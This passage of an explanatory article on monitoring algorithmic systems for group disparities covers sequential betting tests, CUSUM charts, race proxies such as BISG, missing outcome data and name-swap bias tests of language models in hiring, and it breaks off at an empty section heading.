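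The detection limits in the table are rough. Twelve of the 15 characteristics had average gaps below their limits, yet ten of those twelve showed significant gaps in at least 11 diseases. One likely reason is that the limits are based on the number of patients in one simulated population, while the significance tests pooled three. The tests could also detect gaps in false positive rates, for which there were more patients. Auditors should therefore calculate the limit for the specific test they run. Because the data are synthetic, they can't show how often real clinical audits miss disparities, but small groups would cause the same problem with real patients.

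### The trouble with testing every month

If an organisation tests a perfectly fair system every month, using new data each time and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. If the organisation instead retests all its accumulated data each month, the tests share data and the chance is about 20%, but it keeps rising as testing continues. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor with a small chance of error at each moment will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

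Dividing the 5% significance level by twelve keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year of monthly tests to at most 5%. But with 385 people per group each month, each test's chance of detecting the gap between 50% and 40% falls from 80% to 47%. The organisation must also decide in advance how many tests it will run. For monitoring with no end date, it could instead halve the significance level each time, using 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on. By the twelfth test the level is about 0.001%, and z would have to exceed roughly 4.4.

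### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a sequential test that avoids this problem. An imaginary gambler suspects that the system is unfair and bets on its decisions:

1. The gambler starts with $1.
2. Before seeing the next decisions, the gambler chooses a bet between −1 and 1. A positive bet backs the suspicion that the system favours group A.
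3. The monitoring team takes one person from each group and subtracts group B's decision from group A's, counting a selection as 1 and a rejection as 0. The difference is 1, 0 or −1.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + bet × difference.
5. If the wealth reaches $20, the team raises an alarm. Otherwise, it goes back to step 2.

With a bet of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the system selects only the person from group A and shrinks by 20% when it selects only the person from group B. Wealth stays the same when both people get the same decision.

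If the selection rates are equal, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the gambler's average wealth stays at the initial $1 whatever the betting strategy. Suppose the gambler stops and the alarm goes off when wealth reaches $20. If more than 5% of games reached $20, the average would exceed $1, since 5% of $20 is $1 and wealth in the other games can't fall below zero. A fair system therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however often the team checks. Setting the alarm at $100 would lower that maximum to 1%.

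The test's speed depends on how fast the wealth grows. With rates of 50% and 40%, the system selects only the person from group A in 30% of pairs and only the person from group B in 20%. With a bet of 0.2, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.01 per pair

Reaching $20 takes total growth of ln 20, or about 3, so the alarm takes roughly 300 pairs on average. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the team needs about 450 pairs, somewhat more than the 385 for a single z-test. But the betting test can catch a large gap much sooner. With rates of 50% and 20% and a bet of 0.6, it takes about 31 pairs, based on the average growth.

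These bets are best for gaps of those sizes, but nobody knows the size of the gap in advance. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and update it after each pair, moving it towards whichever group the decisions so far have favoured and keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A simpler approach is to split the $1 between a gambler who always bets 0.2 and another who always bets −0.2. One of them then has to multiply their stake by 40, which takes about 370 pairs.

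The researchers compared their betting test with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of data. They used credit, health insurance and census data, and models whose true positive rates differed between groups. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it found a gap faster than the betting test, its false alarm rate was around 50% or higher. When the researchers corrected it by halving the significance level each time, it was usually slower than the betting test.

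People from the two groups rarely arrive in pairs. If ten people from group A apply for every one from group B, the team can compare each person from group B with the average decision for those ten. An organisation may also have collected its data for another purpose and oversampled some people, for example by checking claims mostly in one region. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by giving those people less weight, which keeps the limit on false alarms but slows detection.

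A long fair period can also delay an alarm. After 300 pairs with both groups selected at a rate of 50%, a gambler who always bets 0.2 will typically have about $0.05 left. If group B's rate then drops to 40%, reaching $20 takes about 600 pairs instead of 300. The updating method largely avoids this because its bets shrink when it finds no gap. Chugg and colleagues prove that its average delay after a lasting change depends on the size of the gap much as it would in a test that starts fresh. Larger gaps are detected sooner, but a gap that opens and soon closes may go undetected.

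### Any gap, or a gap beyond a tolerance

The test described so far is designed to detect any gap, so given enough time it will flag even a trivial one. It would typically flag selection rates of 50% and 49% after about 30,000 pairs. A large employer could reach that number quickly and have to explain a difference too small to matter.

To ignore small gaps, the team can subtract a tolerance from the difference in step 4. The team then runs two games, one for each group that might be ahead, and raises an alarm if either stake grows fortyfold. With a tolerance of five percentage points and rates of 50% and 40%, this takes about 1,460 pairs, roughly four times as many as a two-sided test for any gap, because the test has to show that the gap is larger than five points.

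The same idea works for the four-fifths rule, although Chugg and colleagues don't apply it that way. If group A is the reference group, the team can multiply each group A decision by 0.8 before subtracting the paired group B decision. A positive bet then can't make money on average as long as the true impact ratio is at least 0.8. With rates of 50% for group A and 30% for group B, and a bet of 0.25, the alarm would come after about 230 pairs.

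A test may raise no alarm because it has too little data, even when the gap exceeds the tolerance. The audit by Pitsiorlas and colleagues can establish compliance as well as a violation. After each decision, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of selection rates among those more than five percentage points apart, and the best-fitting pair among those within five points. If the data are 16 times as likely under the first pair, the auditor declares a violation. If they are nearly five times as likely under the second, the auditor declares compliance. If neither happens within 4,000 decisions, or before the data run out, the result is inconclusive.

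The researchers ran each audit 20 times on two sets of income data. These are some of the results.

| Metric | True gap | Average decisions examined | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
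| True positive rate | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Pitsiorlas and colleagues conclude that true positive rates are harder to audit because fewer people have the outcome. That is generally true, but in this table the 7.5-point gap in true positive rates was also closer to the tolerance than either gap in selection rates. A gap 2.5 points above the tolerance takes nearly three times as much data to confirm as one 4.2 points above it. The cut-offs of 16 and five come from the theory of simpler tests, so the researchers don't claim an exact limit on errors.

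### Estimating the gap as data arrive

A confidence sequence is a running estimate of the gap, given as a range that the team recalculates after every decision. There is a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true gap, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval offers that chance only at one moment chosen in advance. One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible gap size, starting with $1 each time, and keep the sizes for which the winnings have not brought the total to $20.

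Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build runtime monitors, which are programs that observe a running system and update an estimate after each event. Under their formulas, estimating a gap in selection rates to within ten points either way takes about 740 pairs for a single check and about 3,700 for a range that holds at every moment. An ordinary interval of the same width takes only about 190 people per group when the rates are near 50% and 40%. The formulas require more data partly because they allow for the worst possible rates.

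These monitors assume that the probabilities behind the decisions don't change. Using them may also require knowing how quickly the system's past stops affecting its present. Suppose a bank's decisions depend on credit scores that the monitoring team can't see, and the effects of the past take about five steps to fade. The formula for even a simple average then requires 45 times as much data as it would for independent decisions.

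Averages can also hide recent changes. If a system is fair for 1,000 pairs and then has a ten-point gap for the next 200, the average gap is only 1.7 points. The team could restart the estimate every month, but each estimate would use less data. No estimate of past fairness guarantees that the system will stay fair. Cano and colleagues prove that long-run fairness can't be monitored without assumptions about how a system may change, since a system could be fair for any length of time and then become permanently unfair.

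### CUSUM charts

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect a recent, sustained change. The team measures the gap in each batch of decisions, subtracts an allowed level and adds the result to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, so a long fair period doesn't delay a later alarm.

The version that Narla tested alongside threshold corrections allows a gap in selection rates of up to 11 percentage points, keeps a running total of the excess, and raises an alarm when that total exceeds 10. If the gap in four successive batches is 12, 13, 16 and 15 points, the total goes from 1 to 3 to 8 to 12, which raises the alarm at the fourth batch. Narla notes that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify checks each batch separately, so small excesses don't add up.

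Narla's CUSUM monitor flagged nine of 21 models within two steps because they had never been within the ten-point limit. In a simulated decline, it flagged five more after seven or eight steps. It missed a model whose gap peaked near 13 points because the running total never got high enough to trigger a flag. Narla did not measure false alarms, and a step does not correspond to any number of people.

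Roy and colleagues measured detection delays and false alarms using batches of 1,200 simulated patients. They tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, and partway through they made the model worse for the second group. They ran this 48 times at each of three alarm thresholds, set as multiples of the gap's normal variation.

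| Alarm threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 batches |

If each batch covered a week, the middle threshold would produce a false alarm about every five months. Unlike a betting test, a CUSUM chart keeps producing false alarms for as long as it runs, so the team has to decide how many it can tolerate.

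A threshold that suits one population may not suit another. In simulations of three populations, all 27 false alarms at the middle threshold came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. This second population had the noisiest starting data, which raised its alarm threshold.

Narla used a fixed limit as the allowed level, but Roy and colleagues used the average gap in the first eight batches, which was around 20 points. Their chart would therefore detect a wider gap but would not flag one that stayed around 20 points. An organisation that sets its allowed level this way needs a separate check for existing disparities.

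### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Scores contain more information than yes-or-no decisions, so auditors can use them to detect a change sooner. In the earlier example, where the model's scores fell by three points for group B, an auditor needs about 174 people per group to detect the change by comparing average scores. Comparing selection rates takes about 320 per group with a threshold of 55 and 800 with a threshold of 65. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a similar advantage in the audit with a 9.2-point gap. Using the model's raw scores reduced the average number of decisions they examined from 2,349 to 708, although a gap in scores isn't the same as a gap in selection rates.

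*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) compares groups across the whole range of scores. It ranks each group's scores, splits them into bins of equal size, and compares the averages bin by bin. With ten bins, for example, it compares the lowest tenth of group A with the lowest tenth of group B. This can reveal gaps that cancel out in the overall average, and it doesn't require a threshold or true outcomes.

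They tested the idea on an invented model that predicts job seekers' salaries, using 20,000 synthetic people a day for three days. On the second day, they simulated a software bug that removed every woman's postgraduate degree. Women's average predicted salary had been about the same as men's, but with the bug it was $8,677 lower. Based on the figures they give, the bug should have lowered women's average prediction by only about $4,000, and they don't explain the difference.

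Ghosh and colleagues also report that conventional metrics mostly missed the bug. If an employer selected everyone with a predicted salary above $100,000, the impact ratio would be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. But a conventional z-test at that threshold would detect the disparity, with a z of nearly 12 for about 10,000 people of each sex, so the comparison is unfair to conventional methods. The researchers did not measure false alarms, and they used only one bin, so they compared average scores and did not test whether extra bins help.

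Two groups can have different scores without being treated differently. If an employer selects everyone above 80, a difference between the groups' scores in the range from 20 to 40 doesn't affect who is selected. Score comparisons are most useful as an early warning.

### Choosing a method

The delays in this table come from different tests and calculations, so they don't rank the methods by speed.

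| Method | Main assumption | What it detects | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | Pairs are random draws, or the team can correct for how it chose them | Any lasting gap, or one beyond a tolerance | About 300 pairs for rates of 50% and 40% (calculated) | At most 5% over the whole test |
| Runtime monitor with a confidence sequence | Probabilities don't change | The size of the average gap | About 3,700 pairs for a range of ten points either way (calculated) | At most 5% over the whole run |
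| CUSUM chart | The allowed level and alarm threshold suit the current population | A sustained rise above the allowed level | About 3,000 simulated patients at the middle threshold | One every 21 batches at the middle threshold |
| Likelihood-ratio audit | Random sample of decisions from an unchanging model | A gap beyond a tolerance, or compliance | 191 to 2,751 decisions on average | 2 of 40 audits of compliant models, with no guaranteed limit |
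| Score comparison | The system records comparable scores for both groups | A difference in average scores, overall or in one range | Same day, with 20,000 synthetic people | Not measured |

A reasonable way to monitor a live system is to use a betting test with a tolerance on the main metric and a CUSUM chart on average scores. The betting test gives an alarm that the organisation can defend to a regulator, while the CUSUM chart gives an earlier but less reliable warning. A team that monitors ten groups can keep the overall false alarm limit at 5% by raising the betting threshold from $20 to $200. For rates of 50% and 40%, this increases the average wait from about 300 pairs to about 530.

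### Investigating an alarm

After an alarm, the team should first check for data errors, such as missing inputs, duplicated records or a change in how group membership is coded, because these are the quickest causes to rule out. It should then measure the gap again on new data. The gap that triggers an alarm is usually larger than the true gap, because alarms tend to come when chance has added to a real difference.

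If the gap persists, the team can calculate it separately for each job, location and stage of the process to check whether the system treats the groups differently or the groups have started applying for different jobs or locations. The team can also compare scores with decisions. If selection rates have changed but scores have not, the likely cause is a new threshold or a change in how people act on the scores. If the scores have changed, the team can examine the inputs next.

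Ghosh and colleagues show one way to trace a gap between groups to particular inputs. Some explanation methods divide each person's score into contributions from each input, such as education or experience. Subtracting one group's average contribution for an input from the other's shows how much of the gap comes from that input. On the day of the simulated bug, this correctly attributed most of the gap to education. It doesn't show whether the input is wrong or whether using it is justified.

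Automatic diagnosis can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues tested a tool that chooses between two explanations for a disparity: the model relies on misleading inputs, or the recorded outcomes are less accurate for one group. The tool was right in all 144 cases where there was at most one cause and the researchers had it examine the relevant inputs. When they had it examine unrelated inputs, it missed the real cause in all 48 cases. In 36 it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the disparity to the recorded outcomes. It could name only one cause even when both were present. A team that uses such a tool should decide which inputs to examine before running it, report that list with the result, and treat the answer as a lead to follow up.

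The team should also compare error rates once it knows the true outcomes, since a gap in selection rates may reflect a change in base rates. After it fixes the problem, it can start a new betting test at $1, using only decisions made since the fix. Each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so a team that restarts often should use a higher alarm threshold.

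## What if group membership or true outcomes are missing?

A team can't compare selection rates by race if it doesn't know anyone's race, and it can't calculate a true positive rate if it never learns who was qualified. Both kinds of data are often missing in deployed systems. Most workarounds rely on assumptions, and a wrong assumption can hide a real disparity or make one appear where none exists.

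### Why group data are missing

Group membership is sometimes missing because the law restricts collecting it. US lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit, a restriction meant to prevent intentional discrimination, but the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect and report it for mortgages. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, note that non-mortgage lenders may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily if the answers are used only to check compliance. US employers generally can't ask applicants about disabilities before offering them a job.

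Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that health plans lack race data on most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal their race.

Applicants who don't state their group may differ from those who do in ways that affect the measured disparity. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, and everyone in group A states their group. In group B, three-quarters of the selected applicants do, perhaps because the employer asks again at interview, but only half of the rejected applicants do. The records then show 300 selected and 300 rejected applicants from group B, a selection rate of 50%, so the calculated impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.0. At pymetrics, where about 60% of applicants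 had no race on record, nobody could check for this kind of distortion.

Recording race late causes a similar problem. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used timestamped changes to the records of more than five million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices to compare what an analyst would have seen at the time with what the practice learned later. Delays in recording race were common, and their frequency varied by race. At individual practices, estimates of how common a health outcome was within a group were quite often wrong by ten percentage points or more. A dashboard that updates every month could therefore show a disparity narrowing or widening only because more patients' race had been recorded.

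### Inferring race from a surname and an address

When race is missing, US auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For simplicity, this example has only two racial groups:

1. The auditor looks up the person's surname in census tables. Suppose 30% of people with that surname are Black and 70% are White.
2. The auditor looks up the neighbourhood. Suppose five of every million Black people in the country live there, and one of every million White people.
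3. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each race, which gives 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for Black and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 for White.
4. Dividing each result by their total of 2.2 gives a 68% chance that the person is Black and a 32% chance that the person is White.

In general, for a race *r*, surname *s* and area *g*,

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

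A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by how common the person's first name is within each race. Both methods assume that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this is often untrue, for example because relatives with the same surname live near one another.

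In 2013 the US consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Inferred race could also be used for testing under draft insurance rules in Colorado and guidance in New York, and Meta already uses it to measure who sees housing ads.

Names also give a rough indication of sex, but names and addresses reveal little about disability. Guessing someone's group also raises an ethical objection, because the guess can misrepresent them if it is wrong or expose them if it is right. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) rejects predicting an individual's gender but accepts imputing gender to measure a disparity across many people. An organisation that follows this distinction should keep the estimates away from anyone who makes decisions about individuals.

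### How proxy errors hide a gap

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with selection rates of 50% and 40%. A proxy puts 20% of each group in the other, and its errors have nothing to do with the decisions. The observed rates are then

- Group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%
- Group B: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.875, and the gap shrinks from ten points to six. An auditor then needs about 1,080 people per group instead of 385 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. The two 20% error rates each remove a fifth of the original gap, leaving 60% of it, so dividing six by 0.6 recovers the original ten points.

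High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this when one group is small. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, and the proxy mislabels 5% of group A and 20% of group B, it labels 93.5% of people correctly. But 36% of the people it labels as group B belong to group A, and the impact ratio is again about 0.88. Xin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for regression, the standard method for comparing groups after adjusting for other factors. The estimate for each inferred group is a mixture of the true figures for all the groups, which tends to pull the minority's result towards the majority's.

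The same problem affects outside audits that compare pairs of ads. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* shows that an auditor who ignores inference errors can miss a real skew, and that adjusting for the expected errors makes the test more sensitive.

### How proxy errors exaggerate a gap

The correction works only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the decision. When the proxy is based on addresses, they often are related, because where people live is associated with both race and income. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary lenders, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. For each lender, 70 applicants in the richer neighbourhood are from A and 30 are from B, and the numbers are reversed in the poorer one. The auditor knows which neighbourhood each applicant lives in but not which group they belong to.

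| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the richer neighbourhood | A: 70 of 70; B: 30 of 30 | A: 49 of 70; B: 24 of 30 |
| Approved in the poorer neighbourhood | A: 0 of 30; B: 0 of 70 | A: 6 of 30; B: 21 of 70 |
| True gap in approval rates | 40 points | 10 points |
| Gap if everyone gets the local majority's label | 100 points | 46 points |
| Gap if everyone counts fractionally | 40 points | 18 points |

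The first lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one. Labelling people by the local majority moves 30 approved members of group B into group A and 30 rejected members of group A into group B. Every error widens the measured gap, which reaches 100 points. Because 30% of each group is mislabelled, the simple correction would divide those 100 points by 0.4 and produce an impossible gap of 250 points.

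Fractional counting treats each applicant in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person from group A and 0.3 of a person from group B. This gives the right answer for the first lender, which treats neighbours alike whatever their group, but not for the second, which approves members of group B more often than their neighbours from group A. If a lender instead favoured group A within each neighbourhood, fractional counting would understate the gap. This weakness matters because an auditor might be looking for unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours.

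Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded applicants' race. Their only proxy for race was the racial make-up of each census tract. Assigning labels overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while fractional counting understated them.

The result also depended on the minimum proxy probability the researchers required before assigning a group label. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the gaps more. An auditor should therefore set this cut-off in advance, along with the groups and the decision threshold.

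More detailed proxies may not solve the problem. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by postcode and found that inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger. Gosciak and colleagues found that BIFSG was fairly accurate about individual patients but did little to correct the errors that late race data caused. So a vendor's claim that a proxy is accurate doesn't show that it measures disparities well.

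### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues prove that a proxy generally can't identify the true gap, however much data the auditor has. Their alternative is to report every gap that the data allow. Within a neighbourhood, the auditor knows the share of applicants who were approved, *y*, and the share who belong to group B, *b*, but not how far the two overlap. The share who are both approved and in group B must lie between

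max(0, *y* + *b* − 1) and min(*y*, *b*)

In the richer neighbourhood, the second lender approved 73 of 100 applicants, 70 of whom are from group A and 30 from group B. At least 3 of the approved applicants must be from group B, because only 70 applicants are from group A, and as many as 30 could be. In the poorer neighbourhood, where 30 applicants are from group A and 70 from group B, either group could have received all 27 approvals. In total, the lender approved between 3 and 57 of the 100 applicants from group B, and the other 43 to 97 approvals went to group A. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 14 percentage points in favour of group B to 94 in favour of group A.

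That range is too wide to be much use, but it is a reason not to trust the single estimates of 46 and 18 points. For the first lender, the same method gives exactly 40 points because the neighbourhood determines every decision. In general, the range narrows as the proxy better predicts either group membership or the decision. In their case studies, Kallus and colleagues got wide ranges for mortgages using location and income, and narrow ones for doses of the drug warfarin using genetic data. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from missing labels, so an auditor with a small sample has to widen them further.

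An auditor willing to make assumptions can get a narrower range. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, did this for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. They used BIFSG on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and made two estimates:

- Fractional counting put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This is too low if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who really are Black face more audits.
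- A straight line relating audit rates to that probability gave a gap of 1.34 points. This is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The researchers checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and both held for taxpayers overall. Without these conditions, the range that Kallus and colleagues propose could not even show which group was audited more. The IRS result is strong largely because the researchers had real race data on a subset of taxpayers.

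### When labels are missing during model selection

Missing labels can also affect which model an organisation chooses. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits used to choose between five ways of building a model, some of which use race and sex to reduce disparities. The models predicted income, employment and two other outcomes from US census survey data. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels, either at random or mostly from smaller groups, and checked whether the audits still led to the same choice.

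| Labels available | Share of recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 33.0% |
| 10% | 43.4% |
| None | 60.2% |
| All, but with the audit rerun | 53.8% |

Over all the settings with hidden labels, 37.3% of 22,400 recommendations changed. That figure is not alarming in itself, because repeating the audit with complete labels changed more than half of the recommendations, as the last row shows. The 60.2% is also misleading, because some of the five methods produce identical models without any labels. Counting those as one method reduces the figure to 43.7%.

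Missing labels may matter more than Tomar's results suggest, because Tomar hid labels only while building the models and kept them all for measuring the gaps, the step where most organisations lack them. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the missing labels were not the only difference between them. The study does show that an auditor should repeat an audit with complete data before attributing a changed recommendation to missing data.

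### When only some outcomes are visible

Even with perfect group data, an organisation may see outcomes only for people it selected, such as borrowers it approved or taxpayers it audited. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

When outcomes are known only for the people selected, precision can still be calculated, but true and false positive rates cannot. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay.

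| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 450 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 400 | 500 |
| True positive rate if every rejected applicant would have repaid | 540/940 = 57% | 450/950 = 47% |
| True positive rate if none would have | 100% | 100% |

Precision is equal across the groups, but the lender can't tell which group's reliable borrowers are more likely to get a loan, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Predicting those missing outcomes from similar approved applicants is risky, since a loan officer may have rejected people for reasons that weren't recorded.

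Random review gives a more trustworthy answer. Suppose the lender makes loans to 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group. In group A 20 repay, in group B 30 repay, and the lender loses money on the other 50 loans. This suggests that about 160 of the 400 rejected applicants from group A would have repaid, and 300 of the 500 from group B. The true positive rates are then about 77% for group A and 60% for group B. Because the samples are small, the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 72–84% and 55–66%, but they don't overlap.

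The lender could save money by testing only applicants just below its threshold, but it would then learn nothing about people far below it. It would do better to sample some score ranges more heavily than others and adjust for this when calculating the rates. Random review also has ethical limits, because a court can hardly release or detain defendants at random, even if a lender can risk its own money that way.

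The IRS conducts random audits to measure compliance, and Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of them from 2010 to 2014. They focused on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. They estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreported tax. In simulations, choosing audits to find the most underreported tax would have led the IRS to audit Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants. The disparity came largely from a policy of looking for overclaimed credits instead. Ordinary audits alone couldn't have shown this, because the IRS had chosen them using the process under investigation.

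### When outcomes arrive late

Some outcomes are known only after months or years, and the delay can differ between groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups eventually default, but after three months the lender has learned of 60% of the defaults in group A and only 30% of those in group B. The recorded default rates are 6% and 3%, so group B looks safer even though the risk is the same. Comparing borrowers who took out loans at the same time doesn't fix this. The lender has to wait, or estimate from past loans how quickly defaults appear in each group and assume that the pattern hasn't changed.

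In the meantime, it can watch for warning signs in the data it already has. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this approach on 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five further 30-day periods without using the fraud labels.

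| Simulated change | Periods in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Inputs changed, outcomes did not | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes both changed | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes changed, inputs did not | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until recorded fraud fell to 0.2%. The monitor's readings didn't change, and couldn't have, because the relabelling didn't affect anything it measured. This result therefore illustrates a logical limit more than it tests one. The perfect detection in the other two cases is also less impressive than it looks, because Solozobov compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same period, which no live monitor has, and counted any sufficiently large fall in the monitor's score as a detection.

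The study did not compare groups, but the same limit applies to fairness. If layoffs hit an industry that employs many people from group B, their applications may look the same as before while their risk of default rises. Tracking inputs and scores by group won't reveal that increase. A team needs to obtain the true outcome early for at least a small random sample of cases, for instance by paying investigators to check those transactions at once.

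### Comparing the remedies

These remedies solve different problems, so an organisation may need several of them.

| Remedy | What it identifies | Cost in money | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary questions | Group membership of people who answer | Low | The organisation holds sensitive data |
| Follow-up sample of people who didn't answer | How they differ from those who did, if most reply | Moderate, for staff time and perhaps payments | Repeated requests for information people chose to withhold |
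| BISG or another proxy | The average gap, but only if its assumptions hold | Low | Guesses about people who never agreed to them |
| Bounds | The range of gaps that the data allow | Low, mostly for analysis | No more than the proxy they use |
| Secure linkage to another agency's records | Recorded group membership, for people who match | High, for legal agreements and protected systems | Joining sensitive records, though analysts need not see names |
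| Random review of rejected cases | Outcomes for people the system rejected | High, for bad loans or extra investigations | Low for a loan, high for a tax audit |
| Early checks on a random sample | Outcomes before they would normally arrive | Moderate to high | Depends on how intrusive the check is |

A follow-up sample can be small. In the example where the missing answers raised the impact ratio to 1.0, all 400 applicants who hadn't stated their group belonged to group B. Asking 50 of them would probably have exposed the problem, provided most of them replied.

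Securely linking records gives better information than a proxy, but it rarely covers everyone. Elzayn and colleagues found a unique match in North Carolina's voter records for only 47% of taxpayers, and people who register to vote may differ from those who don't. To protect taxpayers, Treasury staff matched the records in a separate system and left out information on voting and party membership. The rest of the research team received only anonymised results.

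If group membership is missing, a sensible plan is to ask people for it on a voluntary basis, store the answers where decision-makers can't see them, and follow up with a random sample of those who don't reply. If too few people answer, the organisation can use a proxy for the rest, check the proxy's errors against the answers it has, and publish a range next to any single estimate. If true outcomes are missing, there is no real substitute for checking some cases at random. If the organisation judges that too costly or too harmful, it can still report selection rates and precision, but it should state that it doesn't know its true and false positive rates.

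## Do parity checks work on language models?

An auditor who doesn't know anyone's demographic group can still test a language model by stating a group in the text given to the model. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, respond in writing to written requests, called prompts. An employer might paste in a job advert and a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends the same CV twice, changes only the name or stated group, and compares the answers.

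Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models in June 2026 for *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It advanced only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 of those pairs, and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

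Testing with pairs takes much less data than comparing separate groups of applicants. If the answers differ in 5% of pairs, about 980 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap. With separate groups and selection rates near 50%, the same chance of detecting that gap would require about 9,800 people per group.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name-swap test changes only the name in the text, so the gap it measures is the effect of the name on one model's answers to one prompt. The gap among real applicants can be quite different. Suppose a model shortlists 60% of applicants without a career break and 20% of those with one, whatever their names. A name swap would show no gap. But if 10% of men and 40% of women have had a break, the model shortlists 56% of men and 44% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

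Real people also reveal their group in other ways. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time.

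First names were a weak signal of race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for 9–36% of prompts with distinctively Black first names, depending on the list of names, and for 99% of prompts that labeled the user as Black. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that full names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but they also conveyed social class, so a name swap can't separate the effects of race and class.

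### The September 2026 study

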